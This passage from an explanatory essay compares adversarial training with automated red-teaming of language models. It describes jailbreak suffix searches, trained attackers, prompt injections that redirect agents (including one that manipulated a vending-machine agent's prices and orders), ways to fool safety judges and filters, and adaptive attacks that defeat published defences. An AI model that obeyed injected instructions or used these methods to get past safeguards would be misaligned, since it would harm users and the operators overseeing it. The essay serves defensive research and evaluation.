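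Against Llama-2-7B, the trained attacker had a success rate of only 8.0% with one attempt, compared with 23.7% for GCG. Training it first on suffixes found against another model, Vicuna-13B, raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B to 23.4% with one attempt and 48.4% with ten. The judge in all these tests only checked for typical refusal phrases, so the exact rates are rough.

The attacker's own training includes a search for a suffix for each request. At each position in the suffix, the program samples 48 possible next tokens from the attacker's predictions, tests them on the target, and favours those that lower the loss. It then fine-tunes the attacker on the finished suffixes. As the attacker improves, its predictions give later searches better candidates.

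When the defender's parameters θ change, a new search for a particular input automatically runs against the current defender, but a trained attacker's parameters φ still reflect the earlier defender until someone retrains the attacker. This difference is important for adversarial training because it repeatedly updates θ.

### One round, several rounds and continuous updating

The simplest way to use red-teaming results is to attack the model once, put the successful inputs in a set *D*, and train on them:

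$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{a\in D}F(\theta,a)$$

This formula has no maximum in it. The search chose *D* to defeat θ₀, and *D* stays the same as θ moves away from θ₀, so the defender trains against a *frozen attacker*.

Perez and colleagues proposed several repairs of this sort for their chatbot but did not try them. One was *unlikelihood training*, which lowers the probability of a given answer, whereas ordinary training raises it. If a trick question had made the homework tutor reply "the answer is 42", this training would make that reply less likely after that question. Other researchers had already used the method to reduce repetition, contradictions and offensive remarks in generated text. But it does not specify a good reply, so some of the probability taken from one bad answer may go to another. The experiments described below trained models on refusals instead, which avoids this problem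 but may teach the model to refuse too often.

Perez and colleagues also suggested training the attacker and target together, "similar to Generative Adversarial Networks". In those, one network produces fake pictures and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does. They thought that repeatedly finding and fixing failures this way might greatly increase the target's robustness. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same comparison for their attacker and defender. But the picture-making network can learn from gradients that pass back through the other network to the pixels. Text consists of discrete tokens, which block those gradients, so an attacker usually has to learn from scores or from examples of successful attacks.

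Several rounds of attack and repair come closer to the min-max formula than a single round does. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses five rounds by default. Each round trains an attacker with reinforcement learning and saves the prompts that work. The defender, instructed to refuse, then writes refusals to all the prompts saved so far and is fine-tuned on these pairs. The attacker is reset to its original parameters before the next round.

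After the repair, the old prompts no longer earn a reward, and the reset removes the attacker's tendency to write them. Together, the repair and reset push the attacker towards new failures. In one comparison, the repairs added only 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training. After the last round, the researchers train the final defender on prompts from all the attackers together, which reduces the risk that later repairs undo earlier ones.

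Continuous updating has no clear break between rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the defender every few steps, keeping the other frozen. Paulus and colleagues update both in every iteration. For each request, their attacker writes two versions, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version and the more successful attack, and both models learn from these choices.

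Frequent updates alone do not solve the inner problem of finding the best attack on the current defender. Mądry and colleagues ran a seven-step search before every change to the classifier, and their searches usually levelled off after a few steps. An attacker that makes one small update for each of the defender's may still be far from the best attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker alone first, partly because the defender might otherwise dominate.

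### A worked example

Suppose three strategies work on the homework tutor. Asking for a play in which a teacher reads out the answers (A) succeeds 60% of the time, pretending to be a teacher (B) 30%, and asking for one small step at a time (C) 10%. An attacker rewarded only for success settles on A. The developer trains the tutor on this attacker's attacks, and A's success rate falls to 2%. Assume the training doesn't affect B or C.

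The developer now replays the old attacks and measures a success rate of 2%. But an attacker trained again on the new tutor switches to B and succeeds 30% of the time. The tutor is better than before, since its worst-case failure rate has halved, but the replay suggests that the rate is thirty times lower. The table continues the example, with each round repairing the best remaining strategy:

| Rounds of training | A | B | C | Replay of the last attacks | Re-optimised attacker |
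|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | 60% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The replay gives 2% after every round, so it can't distinguish a tutor with one repair from a tutor with three. The last column, an estimate of the maximum in the formula, does fall as the tutor becomes more robust.

In the example, training on A stops being adversarial training once A's success rate falls below 30%. Until then, lowering A's success rate also lowers the worst case. After that, B is the worst case, and further training on A doesn't change it. The argument from Danskin's theorem supports an update on the worst input, which A no longer is. If a developer keeps training on the old attacks, the loss on them will keep falling, but the model won't become more robust.

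Retraining the attacker does not help if it cannot find B. If the attacker can only write plays, it will succeed 2% of the time however often the developer retrains it, and the tutor will look safe. Training on the one-step image attack failed this way because the search was too weak, even though it always ran against the current network. So the inner search has to be strong enough to find the remaining failures and recent enough to apply to the current model.

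*MAGIC* (2026) expresses the same requirement in the language of game theory. It models red-teaming as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees the attack before replying. The solution it aims for, called a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every attack, including attacks that the current attacker never uses. After the first round, the tutor does well against an attacker that uses only A, but it still replies badly to B. If the attacker chooses its inputs with probabilities ρ, then

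$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho}\big[F(\theta,a)\big]\;\le\;\max_{a}F(\theta,a)$$

When ρ puts all its weight on A, the left side is 2% and the right side is 30%. Training on the current attacker's output lowers the left side, but B does not count toward the left side until the attacker starts using it.

### Replayed and retrained attackers in real experiments

The AdvPrompter experiments included one round of this kind. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 attacks with their trained attackers, paired them with refusals, and fine-tuned the targets on them. They then ran the same attackers on requests from a validation set, with one attempt per request. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 0.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 58.7% to zero on Mistral-7B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.3 points.

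When the researchers trained the attackers further against the repaired models, the attacks still succeeded about a third as often as they had against the original models. For Vicuna-7B, that would mean a success rate of around 14%, compared with 0.9% for the old attacker. The repaired models were more robust, but far less so than the old attackers' results implied.

Even the threefold improvement may overstate the gain in robustness. The judge treated phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, and the fine-tuning had taught the models to use them. Paulus and colleagues give an example in which a model apologised and then provided the harmful information, which the judge counted as a failed attack. The retrained attacker also used the same kind of search as the old one, and a different kind might have found more successful attacks.

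The worked example assumes that repairing A does nothing for B, but real training usually has some wider effect. Yun and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from various attackers. Models trained on the prompts of one standard reinforcement-learning attacker blocked 99.98% of that attacker's prompts on average, but only 45.04% of prompts from the attackers that had gone through several rounds. The second figure was 11.25% before any training, so training on one attacker gave some protection against the others. The results varied by model, from 23.5% blocked for Gemma-3-4B to 73.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

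Models trained on the prompts from all the rounds did much better, blocking 99.56% of prompts from the multi-round attackers and at least 99.28% from every other attacker in the comparison. This is good evidence that several rounds find failures that one round misses. However, the attackers had learned to write these prompts before the final models existed, so 99.56% is a replay figure, like the 2% in the worked example. To estimate the maximum for the final models, somebody would have to train a new attacker against them.

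## Where do their aims differ?

The min-max formula covers both methods but doesn't specify what the defender should learn. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated red-teaming, argue that training against red-team attacks teaches a model something different from classical adversarial training. In the classical method, the attacker makes a limited change that preserves the input's meaning, and training keeps the model's answer the same, a property they call smoothness. For example, an image classifier has to keep labelling a cat as a cat after small changes to the picture. A red-team attacker can write any input and succeeds if the output is harmful, so training against it restricts what the model may output for any input. The homework tutor, for instance, must never give away the answers to exercise 5, whatever a pupil types.

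Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define classical robustness by the largest change an attacker can cause in the answer:

$$\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer to the original input, C(x) is the set of allowed variations of that input, and d measures how far apart two answers are. The red-teaming failure score F does not use an original answer, because the judge scores only one attack and one reply.

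### Testing the distinction

The distinction holds well for output that is harmful in any context. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an attack on an image classifier needs a limit on how much it changes the picture, because the correct label depends on the picture. If the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them.

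This difference affects even basic checks on experiments. Researchers testing an image defence can remove the limit on how much an attacker may change the image. The attack should then always succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because an attacker who can type anything may still need a lot of manual work to succeed.

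Suffix attacks blur the distinction. If the target refuses a plain request but answers it when a 20-token GCG suffix is attached, a small addition has changed the answer but not the request. Training the target to refuse both prompts is a form of smoothness. HarmBench's training method, R2D2, fits both descriptions because it uses GCG suffixes while making an agreeing opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

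Defences based on smoothness also work against adversarial suffixes. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that inserting 10% more characters at random into GCG suffixes cut their success rate to below 1%. Its defence therefore runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes the majority result.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, go further by proving a guarantee. Their erase-and-check procedure deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful. When an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter recognises. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than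 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token suffixes, and 21 filter checks cover them all. A filter built on Llama 2 recognised 92% of harmful requests without suffixes, so the procedure catches at least that share when any suffix of up to 20 tokens is added. It also passed 97% of safe prompts.

The guarantee doesn't help when the attack has no suffix to delete, as when a pupil asks for a play in which a teacher reads out the answers. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences, including these two, on six open models with 100 jailbreaks, which were fluent requests that relied on their meaning. Letting erase-and-check delete more tokens made no difference to the attack success rate, and SmoothLLM's random character changes raised it. The researchers took the prompts from public sources and did not optimise them against the defences, but the attacks still fell outside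 the neighbourhood that the guarantees cover.

Restricting outputs, the other half of the distinction, also has limits. Mazeika and colleagues left out requests that people often make for both honest and malicious reasons, such as for encryption code, which is used in both security software and ransomware. Their description therefore fits the behaviours they selected better than it fits harmful requests in general. Whether a model should provide encryption code depends on the context, so banning it outright would be a mistake.

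Prompt injection is a clearer exception to HarmBench's distinction, which pairs small changes with smoothness and open text with restricted outputs. An assistant should send an email if the user asked for it, but not if a web page did. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that records what a model does with a clean page and then trains it to do the same when the page contains an injection. The aim here is smoothness, even though the attacker can insert any text.

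### Small neighbourhoods and open text

Some researchers doubted the value of small neighbourhoods for security well before chatbots were common. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences studied toy games unrelated to any specific threat. They described five levels of freedom an attacker might have:

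| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | A photograph with slightly altered pixels |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems ordinary to people | A voicemail that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Any input with the required content or function | Malware that still works |
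| Anything | A strange noise that gives the same command when nobody is listening |

The people watching the pirated broadcast don't mind the cropping, because they want the filter to fail. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has even less reason to be subtle. Kumar and colleagues note that such a user doesn't need to hide the changes from anyone, so it is hard to apply defences that rely on the changes being small. Most jailbreaks belong in the fourth row, since the attacker has to keep the harmful request but can change everything else. The attacker used by Perez and colleagues comes close to the last row.

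Open-ended text attacks can still be limited to what a real attacker could control. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's account of training an attacker for prompt injection, the attacker can replace one search result but can't change how the search tool works. Some tasks also limit the length or format of the inserted text, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward.

A red-teamer also needs a rule for what counts as a discovery. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had the text, so the attack reveals no meaningful weakness.

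### The worst failure and the range of failures

The attacker in adversarial training looks for the worst input it can make from each starting point. Red-teamers often want many different failures, including some far from the worst.

Perez and colleagues wanted their test questions to be in natural language because real users might ask something similar, whereas users are unlikely to type the nonsensical strings that gradient searches often produce. They wanted varied questions to catch different kinds of failure. They also hoped to learn where and why the chatbot failed.

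The worst case may not be the most important one, as the homework tutor example shows. Asking for a play succeeds 60% of the time and asking for one small step at a time succeeds 10%, so a search for the worst case returns the play. But if one pupil a day asks for a play and a thousand ask for small steps, the small steps cause about 100 failures a day and the play causes less than one.

An automatic attacker generates questions without information about how often real users will ask them. Its training data makes some topics more likely than others, so a failure that is rare in testing may be common in use. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend generating hundreds of thousands of questions and examining small groups of failures as well as large ones. They also say that if no question causes a failure, the developer has evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question tested.

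Some search methods are designed to find varied attacks. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search that scores attacks only on harmfulness can keep selecting the same family of attacks, much as the reinforcement-learning attacker kept returning to invisibility. One alternative, MAP-Elites, sorts attacks into a grid, for example by style and type of harm, and keeps the best one in each cell. It compares a new attack only with the one already in its cell, so a weak attack can stay in the collection even when attacks of other types are much stronger. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses this kind of search to map a model's failures, and contrasts it with GCG, PAIR and TAP, which look for the worst failures.

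The worst case is also harder to find in text than in images. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that human experts often found better attacks than any optimiser. Automatic attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* reports successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. But an attacker that outperforms people may still miss the worst input, and a varied collection of attacks gives some protection if it does.

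Variety can also help adversarial training. *GPT-Red* lists it among the attacker's goals, on the grounds that training against an attacker with many styles lets a developer make good use of much more computation.

### What each method produces

Adversarial training updates a model's parameters, whereas red-teaming produces a record of the model's failures. Developers can act on that record without adversarial training. For example, Perez and colleagues suggested deleting passages from the training text, rewriting the chatbot's instructions and blocking certain phrases.

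Sometimes the person who fixes the problem is not the one who trained the model. OpenAI tested its attacker on an AI system from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker got the system to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards followed. The useful result was a report about one system, including its tools and rules.

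A collection of failures or harmful requests can also become a test set. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, and its rules forbid developers from tuning an attack or defence on the 410 reserved for testing. Using red-teaming for training conflicts with using it for testing, because a developer who trains on a set of attacks can no longer use it as an independent test.

### Resisting the attack and finishing the task

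*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. It proves that at the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. The paper acknowledges that real training may not reach that point.

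Prompt injection isn't a zero-sum game, because both sides can lose. He et al. point out that in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the model can simply refuse. In an indirect injection, the user has made a reasonable request, and the model has to read the contaminated material to fulfill it. It must ignore the attacker's instruction and still use the rest of the material.

They therefore give the defender this reward on attacked tasks:

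$$r=\Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1-\Phi_{\text{attacker}})$$

Φ<sub>user</sub> is 1 if the model completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and Φ<sub>attacker</sub> is the same for the attacker's task. The attacker's basic reward is Φ<sub>attacker</sub>. When a pupil asks the tutor to summarize the volcano page with the hidden instruction about pencils, there are four possible outcomes:

| What the tutor does | Φ<sub>user</sub> | Φ<sub>attacker</sub> | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
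|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the page and ignores the instruction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarizes the page and recommends the pencils | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only recommends the pencils | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to do anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tutor that refuses everything is always in the last row and gets no reward. If the reward were 1 − Φ<sub>attacker</sub>, the same tutor would get the maximum reward. Refusing also gets no reward on clean pages, where the reward is Φ<sub>user</sub>. The two sides' rewards add up to 1 in every row except the last, so the game would be constant-sum if the tutor could not refuse.

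Counting only blocked attacks can be misleading because it misses a filter's effect on ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from under 10% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

*CT0* (2026) measured the effect on 32 tasks, with two injections each, from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for models that use tools such as email. Without a filter, the model completed 42 of the 64 attacked tasks, and the attacker succeeded in 16. With a simple pattern-matching filter, the attacker never succeeded, but the model completed only 18 tasks. The filtered model's average reward under He and colleagues' formula would be 18/64, or 28%. The unfiltered model would earn at least 26/64, or 41%, even if all 16 successful attacks were on tasks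 it completed.

Whether the unprotected model is actually better depends on how much harm a successful attack does. The formula gives zero for both stopping and obeying the attacker, which may be reasonable for a tutor that summarizes web pages. For a model that pays bills, an unpaid bill is usually much less serious than a stolen payment. Yet under the formula, a bill-paying model with a 1% chance of finishing safely scores higher on average by continuing than by stopping, even if the attacker succeeds the other 99% of the time. He et al. point out that this also causes a problem for training, because the two failures need different corrections but get the same score.

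## Why are success rates from the two fields hard to compare?

Papers on image classifiers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. Red-teaming papers report attack success rates, which researchers calculate in several ways and rarely with such a limit. These rates also depend on a judge that can be wrong, and on whether the attacks were designed for the model being tested.

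### What a stated limit settles

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples had a measured robust accuracy of 45.8% when each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels. Anyone can test that network again with a better search under the same limit. True robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change, so apart from sampling error, a measured figure can only be too high, and an attacker that makes more attempts gives a better estimate.

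Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% overstates an attack's success rate, because the result includes pictures the network would get wrong anyway. The network mislabelled 54.2% of the attacked pictures, but it had mislabelled 12.7% before the attack. The attack succeeded on about 48% of the pictures the network had originally labelled correctly. The same problem arises with language models, since GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests in the GCG experiments without any suffix.

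A limit is harder to set for text because a jailbreaker doesn't need to keep the changes small. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) proposes limiting the attacker's computation instead, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in its tests.

A limit on length works less well for text than ε does for pictures. Raising ε gives the attacker more options without making the search harder, but lengthening a suffix adds so many options that the search can test only a tiny fraction of them. In one test, where the attacker also had to keep its suffix fairly natural, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and 20-token suffixes only 32%, so testing only the longer ones would have made the model look safer than it was.

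### Ways of counting

Suppose an attacker tries to get the answers to ten exercises out of the homework tutor, with ten attempts at each. Exercise 1 works every time. Exercises 2 and 3 work once each, on a later attempt, and the other seven never work. This one set of results gives several success rates:

| Counting rule | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all 100 attempts that work | 12% |
| Share of exercises that work on the first attempt | 10% |
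| Share of exercises that work at least once in ten attempts | 30% |
| Share of exercises that work all ten times | 10% |

The third rule suits an attacker who can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the fourth rule, which measures how reliable an attack is. More attempts can only raise the rate under the third rule and lower it under the fourth.

He and colleagues use two more rules. Their *train-time cumulative* rate is the share of training tasks that an attacker broke at least once during its training. This rate can be well above the finished attacker's success rate, because an attacker may break a task early on and later lose the ability to do so. Their *worst-case* rate is the highest of the success rates of three attacks run separately. Trying all three attacks on every task could break more tasks than this rate suggests. For example, if each attack breaks a different 20%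 of the tasks, the worst-case rate is 20%, but the three together break 60%.

### From one attempt to a hundred

How fast a success rate grows with more attempts depends on how the successes are spread across goals. If *p* is the chance that one attempt at a goal works, and attempts at the same goal are independent, the share of goals that work at least once in *k* attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]$$

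where the expectation averages over goals. The table shows three models that all have a success rate of 1% with one attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% for one goal in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, all 100 attempts at a goal fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one attempt succeeds for 63% of goals. In the last row, every further attempt at a goal has the same result as the first. A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these models, although an attacker with 100 attempts per goal would succeed on 63 times as many goals against the first model as against the last. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N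 Sampling* (2026) therefore uses a Beta distribution to describe how *p* varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that worked at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

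The counting rule can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings for generating text, and 31% for GCG. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

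Repeating a plain request many times is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at high temperature, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for a single plain attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak, which used about 50 attempts. Most of its other jailbreaks scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but many elaborate jailbreaks may work no better than repeating the plain request.

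On the same 388 requests to GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had a success rate of 47.4% with one suffix and 86.6% when any of four suffixes could succeed. Much of the difference comes from the fourth suffix, which joins the other three and succeeded 79.6% of the time by itself. Counting a success from any of the four adds only seven points to that. On GPT-4, where the joined suffix did badly, the rate was 34.5% with the best single suffix and 46.9% with any of the four.

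These figures also show that the suffixes tended to work on the same requests. The paper gives separate GPT-3.5 success rates of 34.3%, 47.4% and 79.6% for three of them. If their successes had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on 93% of the requests, which is more than all four covered together.

### Errors by the judge

The simplest judges check replies for phrases that usually appear in refusals. Jain and colleagues list the 29 they used, which include "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". They count an attack as successful if the reply contains none of these phrases. An attack therefore counts as failed if the reply gives full instructions but mentions that they are illegal, and as successful if the reply is nonsense.

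The length of the reply also matters, because a longer reply is more likely to contain a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the target could write shifted success rates by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that number at 512 and uses a trained classifier as its judge.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges on 100 labelled replies, about half of them jailbreaks. The judge from the GCG work agreed with the labels about 80% of the time and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies. A judge built on the small language model BERT missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

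If α is the true success rate, a judge with a true-positive rate TPR (the share of real failures it catches) and a false-positive rate FPR (the share of safe replies it wrongly flags) gives, on average,

$$\text{measured ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make a comparison fair unless the judge's true and false positive rates are also similar for both systems.

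False positives matter most when real failures are rare, as developers hope they will be after adversarial training. Suppose a trained model fails on 1% of tests, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. The measured failure rate is then about 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the flagged replies are safe.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on the same 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. About 45% of the replies were labelled harmful by majority vote. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column is the success rate these figures imply.

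| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

So a researcher could report a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same replies by changing the judge. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its instructions and underlying model.

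Small changes in presentation can also mislead a judge. When Gao put a refusal sentence before harmful replies, the three general-purpose judges changed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. The HarmBench classifier almost never changed a correct verdict, but a short GCG search using its parameters reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies.

The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 90% of Gao's sample, but it did far worse in a harder test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would give 50%, the classifier's accuracy for plain requests was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers had labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals.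 The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to replies that look harmful, and an ordinary set would be easier to judge.

False positives inflate success rates more when an attack gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, an attack on a model that never fails will still have a measured success rate of 63% after 100 attempts per goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

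That correction accounts only for false positives. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, it lowers the implied rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it leaves the rate at about 8%, because that judge mainly errs by missing harmful replies. Both papers recommend the correction, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also advises collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

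Even a perfect judge would not help if the test requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

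A *static* test uses a fixed set of attacks. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker works against the defended model itself. He and colleagues point out that the literature uses "adaptive" to mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that it refines its attack by querying the model repeatedly. A strong test should allow both.

A static test overstates robustness when the defender has learned to resist only the attacks in the test, like the homework tutor after one round of training. Replayed attacks can also succeed less often without any training. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts that each work 10% of the time, tries each one once, and saves the 100 or so that worked. If the developer sends those 100 prompts to the unchanged model, only about 10 will work again. A developer who had trained the model in between might mistakenly credit the training with a 90% reduction.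 Replaying the attacks on the original model as well would reveal the mistake.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, using static attacks or weak searches. Nasr and colleagues used attacks suited to each defence, with plenty of computation, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, against two defences that only reword or mark up the model's prompt, a benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not exploit scoring errors.

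These results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on old attacks does little to show that a defence is robust. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences with different benchmarks and attacks. Static and adaptive attacks also tend to get different numbers of attempts. In He and colleagues' tests, the static attack gets one attempt at each task and the adaptive searches get about 250. Some of the gap in success rates may therefore come from repetition, and giving the static attack 250 attempts too would show how much. The adaptive rate is still the relevant one for a system that attackers can query hundreds of times.

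People remain useful as adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. In a subset where the researchers compared participants directly with an automatic search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. The participants' figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, but a single person can also find what a search has missed. In Zou and colleagues' study, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

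An adaptive test can also fail because its search is weak, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence has no holes. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks prompts containing improbable strings of text, such as GCG's suffixes. They gave GCG the extra goal of writing more probable text, but it couldn't do that and still jailbreak the model. GCG is bad at writing fluent text, though. PAIR's prompts are fluent from the start and would probably pass the filter without any adaptation.

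### What to hold out

To claim that training on some attacks protects a model against others, a developer has to test it on something absent from training. There are several things to hold out, and each supports a different claim:

| New in the test | What a low success rate would suggest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | The defender resists new prompts from a familiar attacker | Train on GCG suffixes, test on suffixes from another run |
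| Attacker | It resists other ways of searching | Train on GCG suffixes, test with PAIR |
| Task | It stays robust when doing other work | Train on summarizing web pages, test on sorting email |
| Harm | It avoids kinds of failure that training did not cover | Train on insults, test on malware |

The first of these is the easiest to pass, since rewording a familiar trick produces new text but hardly a new attack. HarmBench's rules also forbid tuning on behaviours that mean the same as those in the test set. The judge should also be new, because measuring success with the same metric that an attack optimises rewards the attack for exploiting the metric's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had done this.

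"Held-out" can also mean held out from the attacker's training. Zou and colleagues, for example, tested their suffix on 100 requests that they had not used to train it. Success on those requests shows that the attack generalises, but is no evidence of whether a defence would.

He et al. train on 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from one benchmark, then test on 40 pairs from another, using three attacks that the defender has not seen. Changing both the attacks and the tasks makes the test closer to real use than changing only one, but if the defender fails, the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. The test is also small. If 10 of the 40 attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

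A low attack success rate is a good sign only if the model can still do its job. A model that can no longer use an email program can't send the message that an injection asks for, so the success rate falls even if the model is no better at resisting injections. HarmBench tries to avoid measuring skill. For most harmful behaviours, it counts any attempt as a failure by the model, even an incompetent one. Its copyright tests, however, require the model to reproduce the actual text. The largest models did worse on these tests, possibly because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

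Developers therefore need to run ordinary tasks on the model before and after training. For prompt injection, He and colleagues measure the share of tasks completed with clean material and the share completed under attack. For jailbreaks, general tests of knowledge or conversation can miss *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because few of their questions resemble harmful ones. The test set should include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store bleach safely.

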